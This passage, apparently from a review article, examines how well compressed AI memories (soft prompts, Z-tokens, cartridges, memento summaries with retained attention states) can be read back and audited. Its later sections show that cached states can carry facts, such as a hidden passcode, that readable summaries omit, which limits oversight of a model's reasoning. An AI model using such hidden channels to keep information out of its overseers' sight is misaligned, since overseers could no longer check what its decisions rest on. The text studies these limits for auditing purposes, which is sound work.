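| Llama 3.2 (3) | 16 | 81 | 82 | 83 |
| Llama 3.2 (90) | 16 | 86 | 65 | 60 |

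The largest compressors matched or beat the smaller ones on BLEU but got far fewer answers right. Compressors with three or four billion parameters usually scored best on the questions. According to *When Less is More*, large compressors tend to replace the facts of a text with what they already know, and to paraphrase where they should copy. In one example, the text describes a blue-banded bee that shakes pollen loose from flowers. A large compressor's version describes a honey bee and says the flower shakes the pollen onto it.

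The mismatch appears in two model families and at all three ratios, so the evidence for it is fairly broad, but the explanation is less certain. The experimenters measured how many next words were plausible under the decoder's predictions, given the vectors and the correct earlier words, and found more with large compressors than with mid-sized ones. But the large compressors also reached a lower training loss, and greater uncertainty about the next word would normally raise the loss.

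The training recipe, which was the same for all sizes, may also have suited the small compressors better. A check that varied the balance between reconstruction and next-word prediction covered only models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters. If the decoder answered the questions straight from the vectors, a wrong answer could also mean that the vectors held the fact but the decoder couldn't use it, as happened with Tarasov and colleagues' crammed vectors.

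A further experiment in *When Less is More* avoids this uncertainty by having the decoder write out the compressed passage and a model answer questions from the written version. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require combining several facts, the model scored 9 without any passage and 33 with the original. With the text recovered from the smallest compressor it scored 24, or about 60 per cent of the gain from having the original. With the largest Qwen3 compressor, at 32 billion parameters, it scored 15, or less than a quarter of the gain. On QASPER, which has questions about scientific papers, the reconstructions kept between about a third and a half of the gain. These compressors had BLEU scores of 94 to 97 on web text, so either a few wrong words matter a great deal, or the compressors do worse on other kinds of text, or both.

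### What questions can find and reconstructions can't

Question answering tests whether particular facts survive compression and whether the model can use them. Unlike a count of matching words, it can distinguish a harmless paraphrase from an error such as a wrong dose. If the facts in the text are altered before compression, it can also separate what the compressor kept from what the model had already learned.

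Questioning a compressed memory reveals only the facts somebody thought to ask about. If the memory also contains a customer's home address or an instruction to recommend a certain brand, questions about a delivery date won't reveal either. A reconstruction can show such things to a reader who wasn't looking for them. It is therefore the better starting point for auditing an unfamiliar memory, provided that the relevant sentence survived compression.

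A fluent reconstruction may come partly from the decoder. When the vectors don't determine a word, the decoder fills in a likely one, and the output doesn't show which words were filled in this way. If "honey bee" replaces "blue-banded bee", for example, the sentence still reads well and a reader has no reason to doubt it.

The simplest way to estimate the decoder's share is to run the decoder again without the vectors, as with descriptions of soft prompts. Another is to use texts that the decoder can't predict, as Ge and colleagues did with random tokens. *When Less is More* uses altered facts, which leave the text otherwise normal. All of these methods need a known original. If a memory's source is gone, a reader could still decode it with several decoders and trust the words they agree on, though decoders trained on similar text might make the same wrong predictions.

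To remove the decoder's prior knowledge, Ye and colleagues froze the compressors they had already trained. They then trained a new decoder with 158 million parameters, starting from random values, to rebuild passages from the compressors' vectors. With ICAE's vectors, the decoder's loss on unseen passages was 4.29. They convert this to 0.635 on a scale where 0 is a uniform guess over the vocabulary and 1 is full recovery.

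That is nearly two-thirds only when measured against a uniform guess, which any model that has learned which words are common will beat. A loss of 4.29 is about 6.2 bits per token. In the cramming experiments, a pretrained model of about the same size needed only about 5 bits per token to predict old books without any vector. The texts differ, but the new decoder may have learned almost nothing from ICAE's vectors, in which case only the decoder they were made for can read them.

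This result is compatible with Ge and colleagues' near-perfect reconstructions, because Ye and colleagues trained all their compressors to predict further text and then to answer questions, apparently without the reconstruction objective that Ge and colleagues used.

Ye and colleagues' own compressor did far better on this test, with a loss of 0.64, or 0.946 on the scale. It was also better for answering questions, averaging 72.9 on six question sets with the three-billion-parameter Llama, compared with 65.9 for ICAE and 73.4 for a model with the full text. In this comparison, the more useful compressor was also easier to read back.

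### Vectors that look at the same words

The design behind that result addresses a weakness in ICAE. Each of ICAE's memory tokens gathers information from the passage through attention, but no mechanism makes different tokens cover different parts of it. Ye and colleagues found that the tokens' attention patterns were highly correlated. Many tokens attended to the same words, while other parts of the passage got little attention from any of them.

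In Ye and colleagues' compressor, a frozen language model processes the passage, and a small trained module combines the results from all the model's layers into one vector per word. The compressor then distributes these vectors among the slots. Every slot receives the same total weight, and each word can contribute only a limited amount, so the slots can't all fill up with the same phrase. When Ye and colleagues replaced this distribution step with ordinary attention over a nearby stretch of text, the average score with a one-billion-parameter Llama fell from 66.6 to 61.9.

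Vectors with correlated attention may hold different content, since two vectors can draw on the same word and store different things about it. But the correlation still matters for decoding. In ICAE, we have no reason to expect the tenth slot to correspond to the tenth part of the passage, so a reader can't learn what one paragraph said by decoding a single slot. Deng and colleagues could try to decode their gist tokens separately because each one represented its own few words, but some of the information missing from one token may be in a neighbouring one.

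### Codes without a dictionary

If a compressor could use only a fixed list of symbols, a reader could hope to compile a dictionary of them instead of rounding the compressor's vectors to the nearest word. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) built such a system in *Large Language Model as Token Compressor and Decompressor*. They added about 8,000 new tokens, called Z-tokens, to a model's vocabulary and trained the model to rewrite a text as a shorter sequence of them. A decompressor then turns the sequence back into ordinary words.

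Such a dictionary wouldn't work for Z-tokens, because their meaning depends on the context. The same Z-token can produce different words in different sequences, and a sentence can be encoded as several different sequences that all decode to the same meaning. Li, Wang and colleagues do find some regularity. For example, a sentence about a government's economic reforms shares two Z-tokens with a paraphrase about officials and fiscal restructuring.

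To measure this, Li, Wang and colleagues collected the passages around each Z-token's occurrences and used a text encoder to compare them. The average similarity was 0.75, where 1 is identical. This is hard to interpret without the figure for randomly paired passages, since many encoders give unrelated texts a fairly high similarity. The researchers don't claim that a Z-token has a fixed meaning. A list of symbols is therefore no easier to read than a list of vectors if only the model that produced it can decode it.

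The compressor varies the number of Z-tokens it uses, and tends to use more for passages that are harder to predict, with a rank correlation of 0.57 on Wikipedia. Without decoding the sequence, a reader can therefore guess that an unusually long one represents a passage dense with information, but can't tell from the length what that information is.

The reconstruction scores depend heavily on how the decoder runs. At a nominal four tokens per code, Li, Wang and colleagues report a BLEU of 99.3 on Wikipedia for Z-tokens and 98.5 for ICAE. In free generation, Z-tokens scored 58 and ICAE 29 on 100-token passages, and 38 and 9 on 500-token passages. The high scores therefore seem to come from teacher forcing, in which the decoder is given the correct preceding tokens at each step.

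The figures for ICAE conflict with Ge and colleagues' near-perfect exact match on passages of up to 300 tokens, and teacher forcing can't explain the difference. Li, Wang and colleagues used smaller models (0.6 to 4 billion parameters) and may have given short passages fewer slots, whereas Ge and colleagues always used 128. Anyone relying on such a decoder would do well to test it in free decoding on their own texts.

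The 99.3 figure is also hard to reconcile with the size of the code list. A code from a list of 8,000 carries at most 13 bits, and each code stood for 5.1 ordinary tokens on average. The largest model in the study had a perplexity of about 17 on the original text, which is roughly 4 bits per token, or 21 bits for 5.1 tokens. At that rate, the codes would carry too little information to determine the text. Either the test passages were much more predictable than that, perhaps because the models had seen Wikipedia in training, or the decompressor received information from something other than the codes.

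### Reading compressed reasoning

Some systems compress a model's reasoning instead of a document. Many language models write out intermediate steps, called a chain of thought, before answering, and this text can be long. In *Can Reasoning Path still be Effective as Input?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2025) train a small model to supply the reasoning as soft tokens, so that a larger model writes less of it. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, their method halved the reasoning tokens written by a seven-billion-parameter Qwen model, and accuracy fell 5.6 points from 92.2 per cent.

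The soft tokens are trained with a reconstruction objective, as ICAE's slots are. The larger model writes out its full reasoning for each training problem. The small model then receives only the problem and a row of placeholders, and its outputs at the placeholders become the soft tokens. It is trained to reproduce the larger model's reasoning from those tokens, so in principle it can write out the reasoning behind any set of them.

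But in use there is no original reasoning to compare the decoded text with, because the small model predicts what the reasoning would be and the larger model never writes it out in full. A reader could check whether the decoded steps are correct, but not whether they match any reasoning that took place.

A separate network also converts the vectors before the larger model receives them. Li, Liu and colleagues then train the larger model on the converted vectors with a different objective, which rewards similar internal states and similar confidence in the right answer. The text that the small model writes from the soft tokens may therefore differ from the information that the larger model gets from them.

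Arithmetic makes this harder to judge, because a chain of thought for a maths problem is mostly stock phrases around a few numbers. As in the clinic example, a reconstruction could get nearly all the words right and the sum wrong. Unreliable reasoning does affect the larger model, whose accuracy dropped by about 20 per cent when Li, Liu and colleagues gave it ordinary written reasoning from much smaller models. But a correct final answer doesn't show that the soft tokens held the right numbers, because the larger model still has the original problem as text and can recalculate them.

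## Can memory held as cached attention states be read?

Memory in the key-value cache consists of keys and values at every layer, so there is no single input vector to compare with the vocabulary. *MEMENTO* (Kontonis, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) gives the dimensions for Qwen3-8B. The model has 36 layers, each with eight key-value pairs per position, and each key or value has 128 numbers. One cached position therefore holds 73,728 numbers, 18 times as many as an input vector in Llama 3.1 8B.

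If the cache came from ordinary text, a reader can look at that text. A cache that an optimiser has set directly may match no text, but a reader can still have the model write from it, ask the model questions, or train a small network, called a probe, to predict a chosen fact from the states.

Cached states are harder to read, but they can hold more information. In *500xCompressor*, Li, Su and Collier (2025) trained a compressor on scientific papers and tested it on question sets from other fields. They report that key-value states preserve information better than embeddings at high compression ratios. Part of the reason may be how the ratio is calculated. If it counts the tokens each position replaces, cached states have an advantage because each position holds many times more numbers than an embedding, and a comparison at equal storage might give a different result. In the 2024 version,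 the researchers also caution that their training texts and question sets were relatively small.

### Training a cache on questions about a document

In *Cartridges*, Eyuboglu, Ehrlich and colleagues (2025) train a small cache, called a cartridge, for one document. The model then loads the cartridge in place of the document. The method is a simplified form of prefix tuning that keeps the model's weights frozen. A cartridge of 2,048 positions takes up as much memory as the cache of a 2,048-token prompt, however long the document is.

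The training examples come from the model itself, in a procedure called self-study. Suppose the document is a company's annual report of 100,000 tokens. The procedure cuts it into passages of 512 to 4,096 tokens and gives the model one passage with a general request, such as to start a conversation by asking a question about the text. The same model then answers the question with the passage still in view. Training adjusts the cartridge to minimise

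loss = sum over the tokens of the conversation of KL(M(passage), M(cartridge))

Here M(passage) is the model's next-token prediction with the passage in context, M(cartridge) is its prediction with only the cartridge, and KL is the divergence between the two. The requests are for summaries, questions, structured information, practical uses and creative responses. The objective therefore rewards the cartridge for supporting a conversation about the report, not for reproducing the report.

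Across three sets of long documents, cartridges gave answers as good as those from the full document while using 38.6 times less memory on average. The saving was up to tenfold for patient records and a hundredfold for scientific papers. Training a cartridge of this quality for an eight-billion-parameter Llama took about 30 minutes on eight data-centre GPUs, which is worthwhile only if people ask many questions about the same document.

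The most convincing test uses a textbook of Kalamang, a language with few written resources. The textbook has 484,000 tokens, far more than the 128,000 that the Llama model can process at once. With a cartridge made from the whole book, the model translated Kalamang about as well as it did with a 60,000-token version shortened by hand. The model is unlikely to have learned much Kalamang in its original training, so most of this ability must come from the cartridge.

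Eyuboglu and colleagues first trained a cartridge to predict the document itself, token by token. This cartridge memorised a financial report almost perfectly, using 107 times less memory than the report's own cache, but the model answered other types of question badly. Tarasov and colleagues similarly found that crammed vectors stored a text exactly but made the model worse at other tasks.

In the cartridge studies, the memorising cartridge comes closest to recovering a stored document as text. However, the evidence is near-perfect perplexity under teacher forcing, so the model might still fail to generate the text on its own, as with crammed vectors. For cartridges made by self-study, the text researchers recover is answers to questions.

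### What the answers can miss

Answers reveal a document's general content much better than its exact figures. *Cartridges at Scale* (Hardalov, Iglesias and de Gispert, 2026) trained one cartridge per document for Qwen3-8B and loaded the right one for each question. LongHealth and QuALITY are multiple-choice tests, the first about fictional patients and the second about stories and articles. FinQA requires calculations from company reports. Scores are percentages of correct answers.

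| Memory | LongHealth | QuALITY | FinQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| No document | 37.5 | 43.6 | 2.9 |
| Cartridge, 100 times smaller | 77.3 | 76.4 | 23.0 |
| Cartridge, 10 times smaller | 80.1 | 77.6 | 50.7 |
| Cartridge, 2 times smaller | 81.1 | 78.6 | 62.7 |
| Full document | 87.4 | 82.5 | 66.8 |

At hundredfold compression, the cartridges kept about 80 per cent of the document's benefit on LongHealth and 84 per cent on QuALITY, but only 31 per cent on FinQA, which requires the model to pick exact numbers out of tables. Gist tokens also lost exact details first.

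A cartridge can lose information because of its training questions as well as its limited size. Hardalov and colleagues found that the questions the original self-study procedure generates for financial documents favour the prose commentary over the figures in tables. Training does little to make a cartridge store a figure that no question touches. The researchers improved the questions before producing the results in the table, so a cartridge made by the original method may lose more than those results show. A reader who asks about a missing figure can't tell whether the cartridge lacks it or the document never contained it.

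The answers also depend on what else is in the cache. Eyuboglu and colleagues joined pairs of cartridges trained separately on two companies' annual reports, and the model could answer questions that needed both. Hardalov and colleagues overlooked that experiment when they wrote that nobody had explicitly tested such combinations, but their own test was much harder. They loaded the cartridges of all 20 LongHealth patients at once, and accuracy fell from 73.6 per cent with only the right patient's cartridge to 26.0, close to the 20 per cent expected from guessing. Each cartridge still held the information, since it worked alone, but the model couldn't retrieve it from among the others.

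Training the cartridges alongside one another restored accuracy to 77.8 per cent with all 20 loaded. If the cartridges were trained separately, an auditor who questioned them all at once could wrongly conclude that they held almost no information.

### Keys that stay put and values that change

In *Learned Structure in CARTRIDGES*, Diaz (2025) tracked the keys and values separately while training cartridges for Llama and Qwen models. The keys barely changed direction. The values often rotated ten times as far between checkpoints and kept changing late in training. Diaz concludes that the keys act as stable routers that direct attention, and that the values hold most of the compressed content.

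To test this, he trained two cartridges on different documents and replaced the keys of one with the keys of the other. He then asked the model 200 LongHealth questions with five options each. The last column, calculated from his counts, shows the overlap expected if the two sets of correct answers were unrelated.

| Model | Correct with original keys | Correct with swapped keys | Correct with both | Overlap expected by chance |
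|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76 | 68 | 34 | 26 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | 60 | 57 | 28 | 17 |
| Qwen3 4B | 71 | 57 | 40 | 20 |

After the swap, the model's answers stayed coherent and only modestly fewer were correct. But both Llama models gave wrong answers to more than half of the questions they had answered correctly with the original keys. Some of this could be ordinary variation between runs, which comparing two runs with the same keys would measure. The original scores were also low, at 30 to 38 per cent where guessing gives 20, so they had little room to fall.

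Both cartridges also started from the same text, a Wikipedia article about gradients. If keys hardly move in training, two sets that start the same will still be similar at the end, and exchanging them should do little harm. The experiment therefore doesn't show that any keys would work. Eyuboglu and colleagues found that the starting point matters a great deal. On LongHealth, cartridges that started as random numbers reached 29.9 per cent, while those that started as the cached states of the document's opening reached 55.3 per cent.

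Diaz doesn't try to turn the states into words, but his results suggest that if someone looked up a cartridge's keys in a dictionary of keys from ordinary text, the closest matches would probably come from the article about gradients, even when the cartridge stores medical records. Soft prompts have the same problem when their nearest words only reflect where training began. A dictionary of values might work better, but values also change with context, and training moves them far from the states of the starting text.

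### Inventing what the document contains

If questions are the main way to read a cartridge, it matters how the model answers when the document doesn't cover the subject. Laguna, Monteiro and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cartridges++* with Qwen3 and Gemma 4 models of about four billion parameters. They loaded a cartridge and gave the model 1,500 unrelated general-knowledge questions and 541 instructions whose requirements a program can check.

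Cartridges supported better answers about the stored document than methods that keep a selection of its original cache entries, especially at extreme compression. But the model answered unrelated questions worse with a cartridge than with those methods. A cartridge also harmed the model's general knowledge and ability to follow instructions more than having the full document in context did.

Some answers also brought in the document where it didn't belong. Laguna and colleagues had another language model flag answers that attributed an invented quotation to the document or claimed that the document supplied the answer. Mentioning the document or dismissing it as irrelevant didn't count. Such answers were more common with cartridges than with the full document. The model also often answered as though the document contained evidence that was absent, when it should have abstained.

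This is a serious problem for anyone who reads a cartridge by questioning it. If a cartridge holds a patient's records and a doctor asks about an allergy that isn't in them, the model might describe one anyway and cite the records, and its answer would look just like a correct reading.

Cartridges looked safer in an earlier test by Eyuboglu and colleagues, where accuracy on the MMLU exam questions fell only from 54.7 to 54.3 per cent as cartridges grew from 0.15 to 0.96 gigabytes. This shows that larger cartridges did little more harm than small ones, but not how much harm the small ones did. Consistent with Laguna and colleagues' results, Hardalov and colleagues found that when they loaded other patients' cartridges but not the right one, accuracy was 27 to 31 per cent, below the 37.5 per cent the model scored with no document.

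Laguna and colleagues trace the problem to the training objective, which contains only questions about the document. Nothing in it penalises a cartridge for changing the model's behaviour elsewhere. They propose two remedies:

- **Data mixing** adds general questions to the training set, with the model's answers in the absence of any document as the target. Even 1 per cent of such material helped substantially, and 5 per cent cost little or no accuracy on questions about the document. Much larger shares did reduce it.
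- **Routing** leaves the cartridge unchanged and decides for each question whether to load it, by comparing the question with the ten most similar questions from self-study. The router accepted over 90 per cent of relevant questions and rejected over 90 per cent of unrelated ones.

Both bring the model closer to its normal behaviour on unrelated questions. Neither is designed for a question that fits the document's subject but has no answer in it, such as the one about the allergy. A router would probably load the cartridge for that question, and training on general questions doesn't teach the model to recognize when the records lack an answer. An auditor could estimate the risk by asking about invented details and counting how often the model's answers confirm them.

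### Readable summaries with hidden states behind them

A system can also keep its memory in plain words. Kontonis and colleagues train models to divide their reasoning into blocks and write a short summary, called a memento, after each one. The software then deletes the block from the cache, and the model continues from the problem and the mementos so far. In the training data, blocks average about 1,150 tokens and mementos 194.

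One problem asks about all arithmetic sequences of integers that start at 4 and include 24 and 34. In the first block, the model works out the possible steps between terms. Its memento records that the step must divide both 20 and 30, which leaves 1, 2, 5 and 10. A person can read and check this, unlike the gist tokens other researchers have used to compress reasoning. Kontonis and colleagues present this readability as an advantage of their method.

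The mementos were meant to be complete. A model from OpenAI's GPT-5 series wrote the training examples, with instructions to keep every formula, value and rejected approach that later steps might need. Another call to such a model graded whether each memento could fully replace its block and returned weak ones with comments for revision, which raised the share that passed from 28 to 92 per cent. But a separate judge, GPT-5.5, gave the revised mementos an average of 7.5 out of 10, just below the pass mark of 8.

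The method cuts the peak size of the cache by a factor of two to three in most models. On the 2026 AIME, an American mathematics competition, a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model scored 72.6 per cent with mementos, compared with 75.2 per cent for the original model.

The model keeps more than the readable text, though. It writes each memento while it can still attend to the block, so the memento's keys and values can contain information from the block. Deleting the block leaves these cached states unchanged, so two mementos with identical wording could have different states, depending on the reasoning that preceded them.

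Kontonis and colleagues tested whether these states matter by recomputing them. The model first wrote each memento with the block in view. They then discarded the cache and reran the model on only the problem and the mementos. The words stayed the same, but the new states were computed without the deleted blocks. With Qwen3-8B, accuracy on AIME 2024 fell from 66.1 to 50.8 per cent.

The competition has only 30 problems, and the model attempted each one 64 times in the normal condition but eight times after recomputation. Even so, the 240 attempts after recomputation give a standard error of roughly three points, so the 15-point gap is very unlikely to be chance. The cause is less clear. The model had trained only with mementos whose states were computed with attention to their blocks, so the recomputed states differed from those in training and also held less information. Some of the loss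 may come from that difference and not from the missing information.

### Finding a passcode that the summary omits

To test whether the states hold facts that the text leaves out, Kontonis and colleagues inserted a random five-digit passcode into the second block of real reasoning texts. The mementos don't mention the passcode. The researchers trained a probe to predict each digit from a memento's keys and values, then tested it on passcodes that weren't in its training data, so it couldn't succeed by memorising them. Guessing would get 10 per cent of the digits right.

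| Memento | Access to the passcode | Qwen3-8B: digits correct (%) | Qwen3-32B: digits correct (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | None, since it precedes the passcode | 10.8 | 10.7 |
| Second | Direct, while its block was in view | 65.2 | 71.2 |
| Third | Only through the second memento's states | 26.7 | 23.0 |

The third memento is the most striking case because the software had already deleted the passcode's block when the model processed this memento. The information must therefore have passed from the block to the second memento's states, and then to the third's. Most of this information was in the deeper layers. The probe got 10.8 per cent of the third memento's digits right at the fourth layer of Qwen3-8B and 26.5 per cent at the last layer.

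These percentages are for single digits. If errors on different digits were independent, the probe would get a whole passcode right about 12 per cent of the time from the second memento in Qwen3-8B, and about once in 700 attempts from the third. The probe also finds only the kind of information it was trained to find, and training it takes thousands of examples with known answers (here, 15,000), so it can't list the contents of an unfamiliar memory.

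A small experiment suggests that the leak doesn't depend on special training. Kontonis and colleagues trained a four-layer transformer with 810,000 parameters on made-up digit sequences and found the same pattern. The signal weakened with each further memento but was still 1.3 times chance seven blocks later. The signal stayed about the same throughout training while the network's accuracy on its task rose from 77 to 95 per cent, so the network didn't have to learn to pass the digits on. Other systems that delete a text but keep the cached states of its summary will probably leak in the same way.

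The probe shows that states can contain facts missing from the text, but the passcode was irrelevant to the mathematics, so the model had no reason to use it. The recomputation shows that the states affect the answers, but not which information in them does so. Kontonis and colleagues infer from these two results that the hidden information explains the advantage of keeping the states. That is plausible, but probing for an intermediate result that the memento leaves out and the solution needs would test it more directly.

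In either case, someone who reads only the mementos can miss part of what the model is working from, even if the text is accurate and well written.

### Recomputing the cache from the text

The obvious remedy is to always rebuild the cache from the mementos, so that nothing from a deleted block can reach later steps except through words that a person can also read. This takes little extra computation because the mementos are short, but it lowered accuracy on AIME 2024 by 15 points.

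That figure applies to a model trained to rely on the retained states, and a model trained from the start to continue from text alone might lose less. InftyThink, MemAgent and several other systems already work this way, carrying a written summary or memory from one stage to the next. Kontonis and colleagues didn't run a matched comparison with these systems because they differ in data, training and software. It therefore isn't yet known how much of the 15-point loss comes from using readable memory and how much comes from removing states the model was trained to rely on.

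An operator who doesn't want to accept the loss could save the deleted blocks. The model wrote them as ordinary text, so a log can preserve all of the reasoning even after the model stops attending to it. The log would include any fact the cached states might have taken from a block, but it wouldn't show which ones they kept. For important decisions, the operator could also run the task once with the retained states and once with recomputed ones, then compare the answers. If the model approves a loan with the retained states but rejects it with the recomputed ones, the mementos probably don't contain the whole reason, although the unfamiliar states could also have caused the change.

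Recomputation doesn't help with cartridges, because the only text to recompute from is the document, and running the model over it would produce the full-sized cache that the cartridge replaces. A shorter text doesn't work as well. Eyuboglu and colleagues compared cartridges with GPT-4o summaries and other compression methods, and these alternatives lost quality even when they only halved the size of the document's cache.

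Keeping the source document is more practical. Colaco and Lahjouji argue that being able to recover discarded material usually matters more than choosing cleverly what to keep. With the original on disk, a reader can check a cartridge's answers against it and catch an invented quotation or a wrong figure. This works only if the cartridge was made from that document alone. Someone who receives a cartridge from a stranger can't be sure of this, and the document supplied with it could be as misleading as the fair-sounding label on a biased soft prompt.
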